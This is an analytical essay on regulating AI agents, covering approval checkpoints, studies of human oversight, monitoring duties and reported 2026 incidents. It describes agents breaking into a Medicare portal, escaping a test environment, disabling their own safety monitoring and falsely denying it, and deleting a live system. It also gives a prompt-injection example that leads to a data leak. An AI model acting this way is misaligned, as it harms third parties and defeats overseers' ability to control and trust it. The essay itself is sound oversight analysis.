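Many of these problems shrink if tiers are assigned to individual actions rather than to the whole agent. Whatever its overall level of autonomy, an agent could read bills freely and draft a broadband order, but would stop before submitting it. Safin and Balta's account supports this approach. Whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action and the cost of reversing it, not on who authorised it, and a fixed checkpoint lowers the agent's autonomy only at that step. If a user connected a new payment account, the payment rule would then apply, and the tiers for other actions would stay the same.

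Deciding whether an action is reversible still takes judgement. Zheng and colleagues treat sending a command to a chemical plant as irreversible, which is clearly right, and saving a change to a shared code repository as reversible. But if the saved code contains a password and an outsider copies it, restoring the old version will not undo the leak. Small actions can also add up to a serious breach, as in Kaptein and colleagues' example of the emailed records, so a scheme that grades actions needs at least cumulative limits on spending and data sharing.

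The hardest part is recognising the action. When an agent pays through a dedicated payment tool, ordinary software can detect the request and stop it. But an agent using a web browser may accept a contract with the same kind of click that opens the next page. Software would have to interpret the page to tell the two clicks apart, and it will sometimes be wrong. A bank or seller is often better placed to recognise the action, so the business dealing with the agent may have to take on part of the duty.

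Lawmakers could start with acts the law already recognises, such as paying, contracting, disclosing personal data and deleting records. Action tiers seem the better basis for approval rules but are less suitable for duties that concern a whole run, such as logging or providing a way to stop the agent. A system tier could still be useful for those duties if it combined autonomy with access, since an agent that acts alone on a bank account needs closer monitoring than one that only reads the news.

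### What British firms want

In takeaways the DRCF published in April 2026, companies that took part in the British regulators' innovation hub asked regulators to set duties according to what a system does, how much autonomy it has and the context in which it is used. They rejected a single legal label that would divide products into agents and non-agents. Duties might differ between agents that sell to consumers and those that serve businesses, or between financial agents and general productivity tools. The takeaways report the companies' views and do not set out the regulators' policy.

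Sarah Meyers of the DRCF told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that firms that responded to an earlier consultation also preferred to avoid new legislation specific to agents. They wanted rules that focus on real-world impact, and they wanted more clarity about how existing law applies.

Making rules "outcome-based" can conflict with making them "calibrated to autonomy". If an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses the same amount whether the agent acted alone or an employee clicked "approve", so the agent's autonomy should make little difference to whether she gets her money back. Autonomy matters more in deciding what precautions the firm should have taken, because an agent that issues refusals alone needs closer checks than one that drafts them for staff.

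The firms also suggested that an agent's authority should expire when its task is complete, for example when a mortgage-finding agent has secured the mortgage. The agent's permission would then have a definite end, which is a small part of what a self-driving car gets from its authorisation. This would be harder to apply to a task with no obvious end, such as "cut the household's costs".

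## Do human-approval requirements keep people in control?

Requiring approval before an agent pays, signs or deletes something gives a person control only if she makes a real decision. Lawmakers relied on human oversight well before agents existed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, last revised 2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found evidence that people cannot provide the required oversight. He concluded that the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty tools.

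Many of those algorithms produce one score or recommendation per case. An agent can ask a person for dozens of decisions in an hour, and the right answer to each may depend on what the agent did earlier, so the problem Green describes is probably worse for agents.

### Four kinds of approval

"Human in the loop" can describe at least four arrangements, and they ask very different things of the person.

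When each action needs separate approval, the agent stops before every step that changes something and waits for a person to approve or reject it. That person has to understand each request, remember what led up to it and stay alert through a long run of harmless ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default for most users until August 2026.

Under threshold approval, the agent asks a person only when an action passes a set limit, such as a sum of money or a level of risk. The person gets fewer questions but depends on whoever set the limit. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a web-browsing agent whose developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button may or may not be irreversible, so a language model decides whether the agent should ask.

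Standing authorisation means setting rules in advance, such as "never delete anything" or "pay any bill under £50". The person isn't interrupted, but she has to predict situations she hasn't seen. Approving a plan has a similar weakness. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later step. The woman with the household agent could approve "switch to cheaper broadband" without learning that the contract lasts two years.

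Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, roughly, that a human supervise high-risk systems and be able to interrupt them. Under this arrangement, the agent keeps going unless somebody stops it, so the supervisor has to notice a problem and react in time. A supervisor can do this while an agent codes for an hour, but not while it makes a payment that takes a second.

Products often combine these arrangements. OpenAI's browser agent Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

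### What users do with approval prompts

The most detailed usage data mostly concern programmers and come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

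Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users are stopping harm, because the most common reasons for them mostly concern getting the work done. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

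Users who keep approval prompts on rarely refuse one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put acceptance at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August. A high rate does not prove carelessness, since most commands are safe. Users do push back on the direction of the work, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents. Many have turned the prompts off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had either used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

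*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned prompts off and let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a script called setup.py, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

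### How often do people catch a harmful action?

Anthropic commissioned the largest test. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published this result to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own code was at risk. Developers may well be more careful with their own projects.

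People did better in a smaller experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A prompt injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, then ask permission to send the file to the auditor. Nothing in the request itself looks wrong, as in Kaptein and colleagues' example of the emailed records.

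Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
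| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence brought a further gain, but that gain could be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Even with the best display, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests.

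*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which standing rules did worse than expected. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved every action separately blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. The rate was about 20 percentage points lower among those who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

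The rules failed mainly because participants mostly used them to put off decisions. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked for approval, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. Yet they felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

Some of those approvals were probably sensible. Of the 34 people who approved each action separately, 30 allowed the agent to make an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Accepting unrequested help is a way of exercising control, so Yan's figures overstate the failure somewhat. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison a little.

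The catch rates in these three experiments run from 13.6% to about 76%. The experiments differed in their participants, their tasks and how often bad requests appeared. Half of the requests were bad in Hossain and colleagues' experiment and more than a third were in Yan's, while Anthropic's testers saw only one bad request. Someone who meets a bad request every few minutes has reason to stay suspicious. Harmful requests are presumably rare in ordinary use, so the lowest figure may be the most realistic, despite the problems with the study behind it.

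### Confidence is a poor guide

People also tend to accept a machine's work without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 programmers to complete tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks did not detect (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026). Participants fixed 27.8% of these defects in the first round and, after seeing their results, 51.4% in the second. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix a defect, they had rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

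Participants' vigilance seems to have faded quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. These numbers are small. Participants with more Python skill did better, but those with more experience using agents did not, so practice at delegating may not make someone a better overseer.

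Better displays can add to reviewers' false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of a browser agent's steps and tested it on 12 people. With the new display, participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

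People who supervise an agent as it works may not follow everything it does. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants helped screen-operating agents avoid manipulative web pages, often by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and some missed actions because the screen changed so fast. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a survey of software practitioners in which 25.2% said their attention to what agents did was limited or had declined.

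### A worked illustration

A simple calculation shows why more prompts can mean less safety. Let N be the number of actions, p the share that are harmful, f the share of harmful actions the agent sends for approval, and d the share of those that the reviewer catches. The expected number of harmful actions that pass is:

N × p × (1 − f × d)

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 0.5% of them, or five, are harmful. If 80% of the harmful actions reach the reviewer (f = 0.8), she sees four. If she catches half of those (d = 0.5), she catches two. The other three go through, two because she missed them and one because it never reached her.

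Now suppose the company gets stricter and sends her everything, so f is 1. Whether this helps depends on how it affects d. The values below are invented, except for the catch rate in the fourth row.

| Approval design | f | d | Harmful actions that pass, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.00 |
| Every action, with the reviewer as alert as before | 1 | 0.5 | 2.50 |
| Every action, with a tired reviewer | 1 | 0.3 | 3.50 |
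| Every action, with the catch rate from Anthropic's test | 1 | 0.136 | 4.32 |
| Fewer prompts with better information | 0.6 | 0.75 | 2.75 |

The stricter policy is safer only if d stays above 0.4. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more complex model, in which sending more actions to a reviewer who tires can make oversight less safe. Both results come from models rather than studies of people.

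Reviewing requests also takes time. The median decision took 33 seconds with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. At that pace, the reviewer would need more than nine hours to make 1,000 decisions. If she also refused legitimate requests as often as their participants did, she would block about 140 harmless actions and catch a handful of harmful ones.

The formula treats all harmful actions equally, so a badly worded draft counts as much as an emptied bank account. A low f may therefore be acceptable if the actions that skip approval are easy to undo. The formula also assumes that p and d are independent, but an attacker could link them. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work from Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down, which would lower d as p rose.

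### What else approval does

Requiring human approval can establish who is responsible for an agent's action, as well as catch mistakes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that someone can know an agent called a tool without knowing who authorised the call or whether a checkpoint came first. An approval record can supply both facts.

Approval can also record consent. If the woman had approved the broadband contract on a screen showing the price and the term, she could hardly claim later that she never agreed to it. If the agent never asked her, its provider would have more trouble claiming that she had agreed. Approval also slows the agent to her pace, so it cannot sign ten contracts while she is asleep, even if she would eventually approve them all.

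These are good reasons to require approval for contracts and payments, though they hardly justify it for every file edit. They also depend on what the reviewer could see. A company could use an approval record to blame a reviewer who had a one-line description and 16 seconds to decide, which is close to what Green feared. A fair record would include what was on the reviewer's screen at the time of approval. A court could then treat the approval as evidence of consent, but not as proof that the company had taken enough care.

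### Which designs does the evidence favour?

The results favour asking for human approval at only a few points, before actions that are hard to undo, and giving the approver enough information to judge those actions. This conclusion combines several findings, and no experiment described here directly compared this design with approval of every action.

Checkpoints for irreversible actions could be rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls made by agents using its models through its public API appeared irreversible, which would mean about eight prompts per 1,000 actions. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls. Almost half were for software engineering, so the share would probably be higher for a shopping agent.

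Checking partway through a long task also helps. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair the agents' mistakes. People finished 13.54% faster with a few intermediate checks than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. However, the experiment did not test whether people would stop a harmful act.

Since so many users switch approval prompts off, the most important ones should probably stay on. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where an agent must always ask before it submits a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The agent never needs approval to read logs or documentation.

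The prompt should repeat the user's original instruction and state the combined effect of the action and earlier steps. For the broadband contract, that means the cost over the full term, the exit fee and the personal data the seller will receive. Software other than the agent should record these facts. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' own reports mentioned only about one action in eleven in the coding sessions it examined.

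Narrow permissions and automated checks can handle most of the remaining actions. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers saw, and it did not get worse over a session. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about agent security, agrees that constantly asking people to approve actions does not produce safe behaviour, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting prompt injection.

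Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands and software caught most of them, yet only the testers' review would satisfy a law that required a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively, and should not yet prescribe particular forms of human involvement. The company would benefit from that flexibility. Its argument is persuasive against requiring approval for every action, but much less persuasive against a narrow rule that an agent must ask before it binds someone to a contract.

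Organisations can also support their reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating tasks, sharing long reviews between several people and keeping the reviewer separate from anyone who benefits from approval. To test whether any of this works, an organisation could plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests and count how many its reviewers catch. This would be more informative than the rejection rates IMDA suggests tracking, because the organisation would know the correct decision on each planted request. Green wanted government agencies to produce evidence, before adopting an algorithm, that people can oversee it as required. A regulator could ask the same of a company that relies on human approval to make its agent safe.

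## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about monitoring duties?

Approval checkpoints cover only the actions somebody thought to list, and reviewers miss some of the bad ones. Post-deployment monitoring (watching, logging and reviewing what an agent does once it is in use) has to catch the rest. In the best-documented incident of 2026, the developer had the records but took almost two months to notice what was in them, and no law in the country concerned required it to tell anyone.

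### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got the Medicare portal's server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

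Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the breach at the time. After a separate incident in July, OpenAI reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found it. In the July incident, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore, an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The news then took another month to leave OpenAI and more than a week to reach the top of the Australian government.

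| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Alerts while the agent was running |
| From the record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | A reporting deadline |
| From the email to its discovery in a public inbox | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | An agreed contact point with staff on duty |
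| From the inbox to the prime minister's office and the cyber security coordinator | 11 to 19 September | 8 days | Rules on whom to tell inside government |

The agency, too, was slow to follow up. It alerted the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents.

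### Would a reporting duty have helped?

Australia's existing reporting duties fall mainly on the organisation that suffers an incident. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents, and organisations that lose personal data must notify people if serious harm is likely. Since May 2025, businesses with a turnover of at least $3 million have had to report a ransom payment within 72 hours (Protiviti, 2026). None of these rules required OpenAI to report what its agent had done to someone else, and Services Australia could not report the breach because it had not noticed it.

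Foreign law probably did not require a report either. Nobody was hurt, so the 15-day reporting deadline in California's SB 53 probably did not apply. The EU's reporting duty for the largest models depends partly on whether the AI Act covers a developer's internal tests, which is unsettled.

If Australia had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, as New York soon will for its own list of incidents, the government would have heard by 15 August, counting from 12 August. That is 26 days earlier than it did. A 15-day deadline would have informed the government two weeks earlier. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew, which is the longest delay in the table.

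OpenAI could also have disputed when the reporting period began. It said it had aimed to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, though it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. There was some reason to wait, since a vague warning about a possible intrusion can waste a security team's week. But the agency needed to know that its server was vulnerable, and OpenAI could have said so in two lines. A deadline for a short first notice, with details to follow, would suit both sides better than a deadline for a full report.

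A duty to keep logs would not have changed the timing, because OpenAI already had them. But without the logs, nobody could have reconstructed in August what the agent did in June, and a company that deleted its records after 30 days would have had none left from the incident. Anthropic told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that it had also reviewed its transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

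OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the access happened during internal training and evaluation, so the agent was also not deployed in the ordinary sense. A monitoring duty that begins when a product goes on sale, or when a customer starts using it, would not have covered this agent.

### Agents that weakened their monitoring

OpenAI disclosed further cases in the autumn. By 16 October it had published 19 of them, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that on 20 October the company described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

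These two cases come closer to triggering California's reporting duty than the Medicare breach does. A false denial looks much like the deception that SB 53 covers, but it is less clear that the denial showed the catastrophic risk the law also requires. OpenAI said the behaviour could be benign over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. If the duty applied, OpenAI, as the developer, had to tell the state within 15 days of the discovery, though the public would not necessarily have heard any sooner.

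Any rule that relies on monitoring has to account for agents that can change the settings of their monitoring software, because the absence of an alert then means very little. The Five Eyes agencies advise preventing agents from writing to logs, and the same reasoning applies to alert rules and stop controls.

### The Amazon outage

Deployers have also had failures, including one at Amazon, though the company disputes the usual account of it. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system in mid-December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent decided to delete the environment and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour interruption. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval.

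In *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, Amazon acknowledges an interruption but blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. Amazon says the interruption affected one service, a tool that shows customers what they spend on cloud computing, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. So some retellings are wrong to say that an AI agent took down Amazon's cloud.

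Amazon's explanation is fair but incomplete. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the same system by hand. That doesn't make the agent irrelevant, because somebody gave it those permissions and, according to the newspaper, it chose the drastic option. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems, which is a sensible remedy whichever account is right.

Amazon had told the newspaper that the affected service was in mainland China. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report larger incidents, whether faults or attacks, within hours, but an outage in a spending tool would almost certainly fall below the threshold. The United States had no general duty to report such an event either. Earlier notice would have helped little anyway, since Amazon's staff could see that the service was down. The useful controls were those that apply before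 the agent acts, namely narrower permissions or a second person's approval for deletions.

In the Medicare breach, by contrast, nothing stopped working, so only someone who examined the agent's actions or the server's records could have found the breach. Monitoring duties matter most for this kind of harm.

### What Australia has proposed and what is law

The Australian government commissioned a review in September. The resulting *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, finds that the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were "inadequate". It also criticises the government's own arrangements. Officials had designed and tested their processes for malicious cyber activity, and they did not consider the incident's wider implications early because they were unsure how novel it was.

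On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations, which it published before the full review. Their wording is cautious. Recommendation 3 asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents that agents cause. Recommendation 4 asks it to explore ways to support timely reporting, including reports of near misses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one suggestion is to protect those who disclose, on the model of Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how the government may use what a company tells it about a cyber incident.

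Ministers went further than the recommendations. They announced a new AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and said the existing AI Safety Institute would assess models independently, as reported in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Bot Mutiny lists six obligations under consideration. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
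- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

None of this is law yet. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that legislation is expected in early 2027 and that the government has yet to specify the penalties, although its headline says that Australia "legislates" the six obligations. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) correctly states that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. Some privacy rules from a 2024 act take effect on 10 December 2026, but these require organisations to explain certain automated decisions in their privacy policies and do not cover reporting a runaway agent.

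Of the six obligations, keeping controls in place throughout development is probably the most important for a case like the Medicare breach, because it would cover an agent that a company never released. The term "rapidly" will need a specific time limit. As described so far, the obligations apply only to companies that develop frontier models, so they would not cover a deployer whose purchased agent deletes a customer's records.

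The criminal proposals are less settled. Under Recommendation 8, officials would consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia's existing computer offences generally depend on what a person knew and intended, so they are poorly suited to cases where an agent picks the target itself. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the June breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not directly answer when asked whether the company would have broken the proposed laws.

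The threat of criminal liability can discourage prompt reporting. A company that fears prosecution may let its lawyers study an incident for weeks before it tells anyone, and a company that doesn't monitor its agents may find no incidents to report. Protecting companies that disclose early would reduce the delays. The "reasonable steps" test could encourage monitoring if courts treat a failure to monitor as unreasonable. Parliament could also make the reporting deadline run from when a company should have discovered an incident, though a regulator would then need to know what competent monitoring looks like.

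### What continuing monitoring takes

Competent monitoring starts with a log that shows, for each action, which agent acted, on whose authority, which tool it used, what the tool acted on and when. The developer or deployer has to keep this log because the operators of the systems an agent accesses can see much less. A web server typically records an address and a request, and an agent that is breaking in has no reason to identify itself.

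Somebody must then decide which log entries trigger an alert. Singapore's IMDA suggests attempts at unauthorised access as one trigger. The Medicare case supports this, because the agent failed to get non-public data from one government body before it broke into another. An alert on the failed attempt might have let OpenAI stop the agent before the breach. Another trigger could be creating a file on a stranger's server, which a research task should never involve. Both rules are easy to write in hindsight, but an open-ended agent will find problems that no rule covers.

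An alert also has to reach someone with the authority and the means to stop the agent. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The figure is for OpenAI's own systems and doesn't cover agents that customers run elsewhere. An agent that acts every two seconds would take about 17 more actions after the order, which is tolerable, but someone has to notice the problem before they can give the order. The Medicare breach happened at around four or five in the morning in Australia, which was late morning at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Staff were presumably at work, but without an alert they had no reason to order a halt.

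Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. The agent may have sent a payment or a file, so whoever stops it needs a list of its actions and whom they affected. That list should also make up most of the first notice to the authorities.

A reporting rule has to specify which incidents count, when the deadline starts running and where the report goes. OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. If a law set a 72-hour deadline without naming a staffed contact point, reports could still be delayed by a day or two.

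### The cost of watching

A developer running billions of agent sessions cannot have people read them all. Someone who read one session a minute, without sleeping, would need about 1,900 years for each billion. Software has to screen the sessions first, and even very accurate software produces many false alarms when real incidents are rare.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 in every billion sessions involve a break-in, and that a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless sessions. Over a billion sessions, it would produce 90 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 1,100 would be real. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take eight or nine people working full-time for a year, which a frontier developer can afford. If the detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless sessions, the work would grow tenfold, and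 the reviewers would probably start dismissing alerts as readily as programmers approve prompts.

A small deployer with one refund agent has far fewer sessions to check but may have nobody trained to check them. A short list of alerts on payments, deletions and refused access would probably help it more than a complete record of everything the agent wrote. The firm should still keep the fuller log for a while, in case it learns of a problem late. EU and Chinese law require certain logs to be kept for six months, which would have covered the 54 days in the Medicare case.

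Monitoring agents also means monitoring the people who use them. OpenAI's June logs recorded an internal test, so reading them invaded few people's privacy. The household agent's logs would contain the woman's bills, her emails and perhaps her medical appointments. She might reasonably prefer to put up with an occasional bad payment than let the provider's staff read all of that to catch it. An employer that logs an office agent also gets a detailed record of what its employees asked for and when they were working, which a manager could use for other purposes.

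Some of this conflict is avoidable. The provider could routinely record only actions (a payment of £40 to a named broadband company at 14:02, under a given permission) and store message content separately, for a shorter time, allowing access only after an alert. Alerts about ordinary overspending could go to the woman instead of the provider. But some harm shows only in the content. A log entry reading "email sent to supplier" looks the same whether the email contained a question or her bank details, so the provider would need software to scan the text, which is still surveillance even if no employee reads the result.

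## Where do technology-neutral rules leave gaps?

Most laws that govern AI agents today do not mention them. Consumer and data protection laws are technology-neutral, meaning they govern conduct or outcomes whatever tool a business uses. British regulators rely almost entirely on such rules. In China, Singapore and the EU, similar rules cover most of what a household agent does day to day.

### The case for neutral rules

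The biggest advantage of technology-neutral rules is that they already apply. A business whose agent misleads customers is breaking consumer law now. The EU's high-risk rules, by contrast, start in December 2027 at the earliest, and China has only begun drafting its mandatory security standard.

Courts can also apply existing law to new tools without much trouble. Respondents to the DRCF cited Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which an airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered compensation under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. CCIA (2025), a trade body for technology companies, argues that agents raise few new questions about liability, since lawyers have already had to consider who pays for the mistakes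 of driverless cars and defamatory chatbots.

Neutral rules also remain useful as technology changes. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 and had to add separate rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Nannini and colleagues think the EU deliberately left "agent" undefined because the Act regulates AI systems, not particular ways of building them. A definition would also give developers a way to avoid the rules. If duties depended on the Chinese agencies' definition, a developer might remove an agent's memory to escape them.

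Finally, technology-neutral rules prohibit a harm regardless of the design of the tool that causes it. A landlord who turns tenants away because of their ethnicity breaks the law whether he uses an agent, a spreadsheet or his own judgement. A ban that covered only agents would give him a reason to use a spreadsheet instead.

Many British firms find this case convincing, which explains the preference IAPP reported for avoiding new acts of Parliament about agents. CCIA (2026) wants regulators to test existing general and sector rules before writing new ones, and expects most new measures to be sector-specific. In its *Response to call for views* (2025), the banking trade body UK Finance asks supervisors to concentrate on points of genuine uncertainty. The CMA also opposes sweeping new rules for now, according to *AI agents are starting to act for consumers* by the law firm Bristows.

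The DRCF's *Call for Views*, to which CCIA and UK Finance replied, asked about the difficulties businesses face when they develop or deploy agents, so these respondents are not a cross-section of the public. Firms may be right that existing law is enough, but only if someone enforces it. Lorna McGregor, a professor at the University of Essex, told IAPP that civil society groups lack trust because they see little enforcement.

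The UK can also make rules about agents without new acts of Parliament. Secondary legislation requires the ICO to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. According to Digital Watch's summary of the DRCF paper, the code is expected to address agents directly and to carry weight as evidence in enforcement cases.

### The household agent's day under four sets of rules

Suppose a company runs the household agent as an online service, and the woman who uses it lives in each of these places in turn. The table shows the main binding rules for each of the agent's five actions. "Before" means a rule requires approval or a check before the agent acts, and "after" means somebody may owe a refund, compensation or a fine.

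| Action | China | Singapore | United Kingdom | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the bills | Before: consent or another legal ground, once. Record: network log | Before: consent or another legal ground, once | Before: a legal ground, once, and probably an impact assessment | Before: as in the UK, plus rules on confidential communications |
| Cancels a subscription | Record: network log. After: claim if someone was at fault | After: contract or negligence claim | After: contract or consumer law claim | After: contract or consumer law claim |
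| Accepts the broadband contract | Before: seller checks her identity. After: claim if someone was at fault | After: contract or consumer law claim | Before: explicit acknowledgement of the duty to pay. Record: written confirmation. After: usually 14 days to cancel | Same as the UK |
| Pays the fee | Record: payment firm's records. After: payment firm usually bears unauthorised losses unless she was at fault | Record: bank's records. After: dispute with the card issuer | Before: bank authentication for many online payments. Record: bank's records. After: refund if unauthorised | Same as the UK |
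| Passes on personal data | Before: separate consent. Record: impact assessment, kept three years | Before: consent or another legal ground, possibly given at the start | Before: a legal ground, but not necessarily consent. After: fine or compensation | Same as the UK |

China's rule requiring separate consent for passing on data is the only entry that clearly obliges the agent's provider to get the woman's agreement to a particular kind of act. It does so only if the provider, rather than the woman, counts as the party that handles the data.

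British and European contract law already requires a kind of approval checkpoint for online purchases. A seller's order button must make clear that clicking it creates a duty to pay, or the customer is not bound. Lawmakers wanted shoppers to pause before committing themselves, but an agent can click the button immediately, so a seller may comply even though nobody paused. A court could decide that the agent's click was not the customer's acknowledgement. Courts will probably be reluctant to go that far, because it would cast doubt on every online purchase an agent makes.

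The woman might also lack a record of the agent's choices. Her confirmation email and card statement would prove what happened, but not which instruction the agent was following or which offers it rejected. British and EU data protection law would generally let her request a copy of her data in the provider's logs, but no rule in the table clearly requires the provider to log those choices.

### Purposes and open goals

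Critics use the word "gap" for three different problems. A rule is missing if nobody has the relevant duty, unclear if the duty exists but nobody can say what it requires of an AI agent, and unenforced if it is clear enough but no authority applies it. New legislation is the natural remedy for a missing rule. An unclear rule may need only guidance or a test case, and an unenforced one needs staff and a regulator willing to act.

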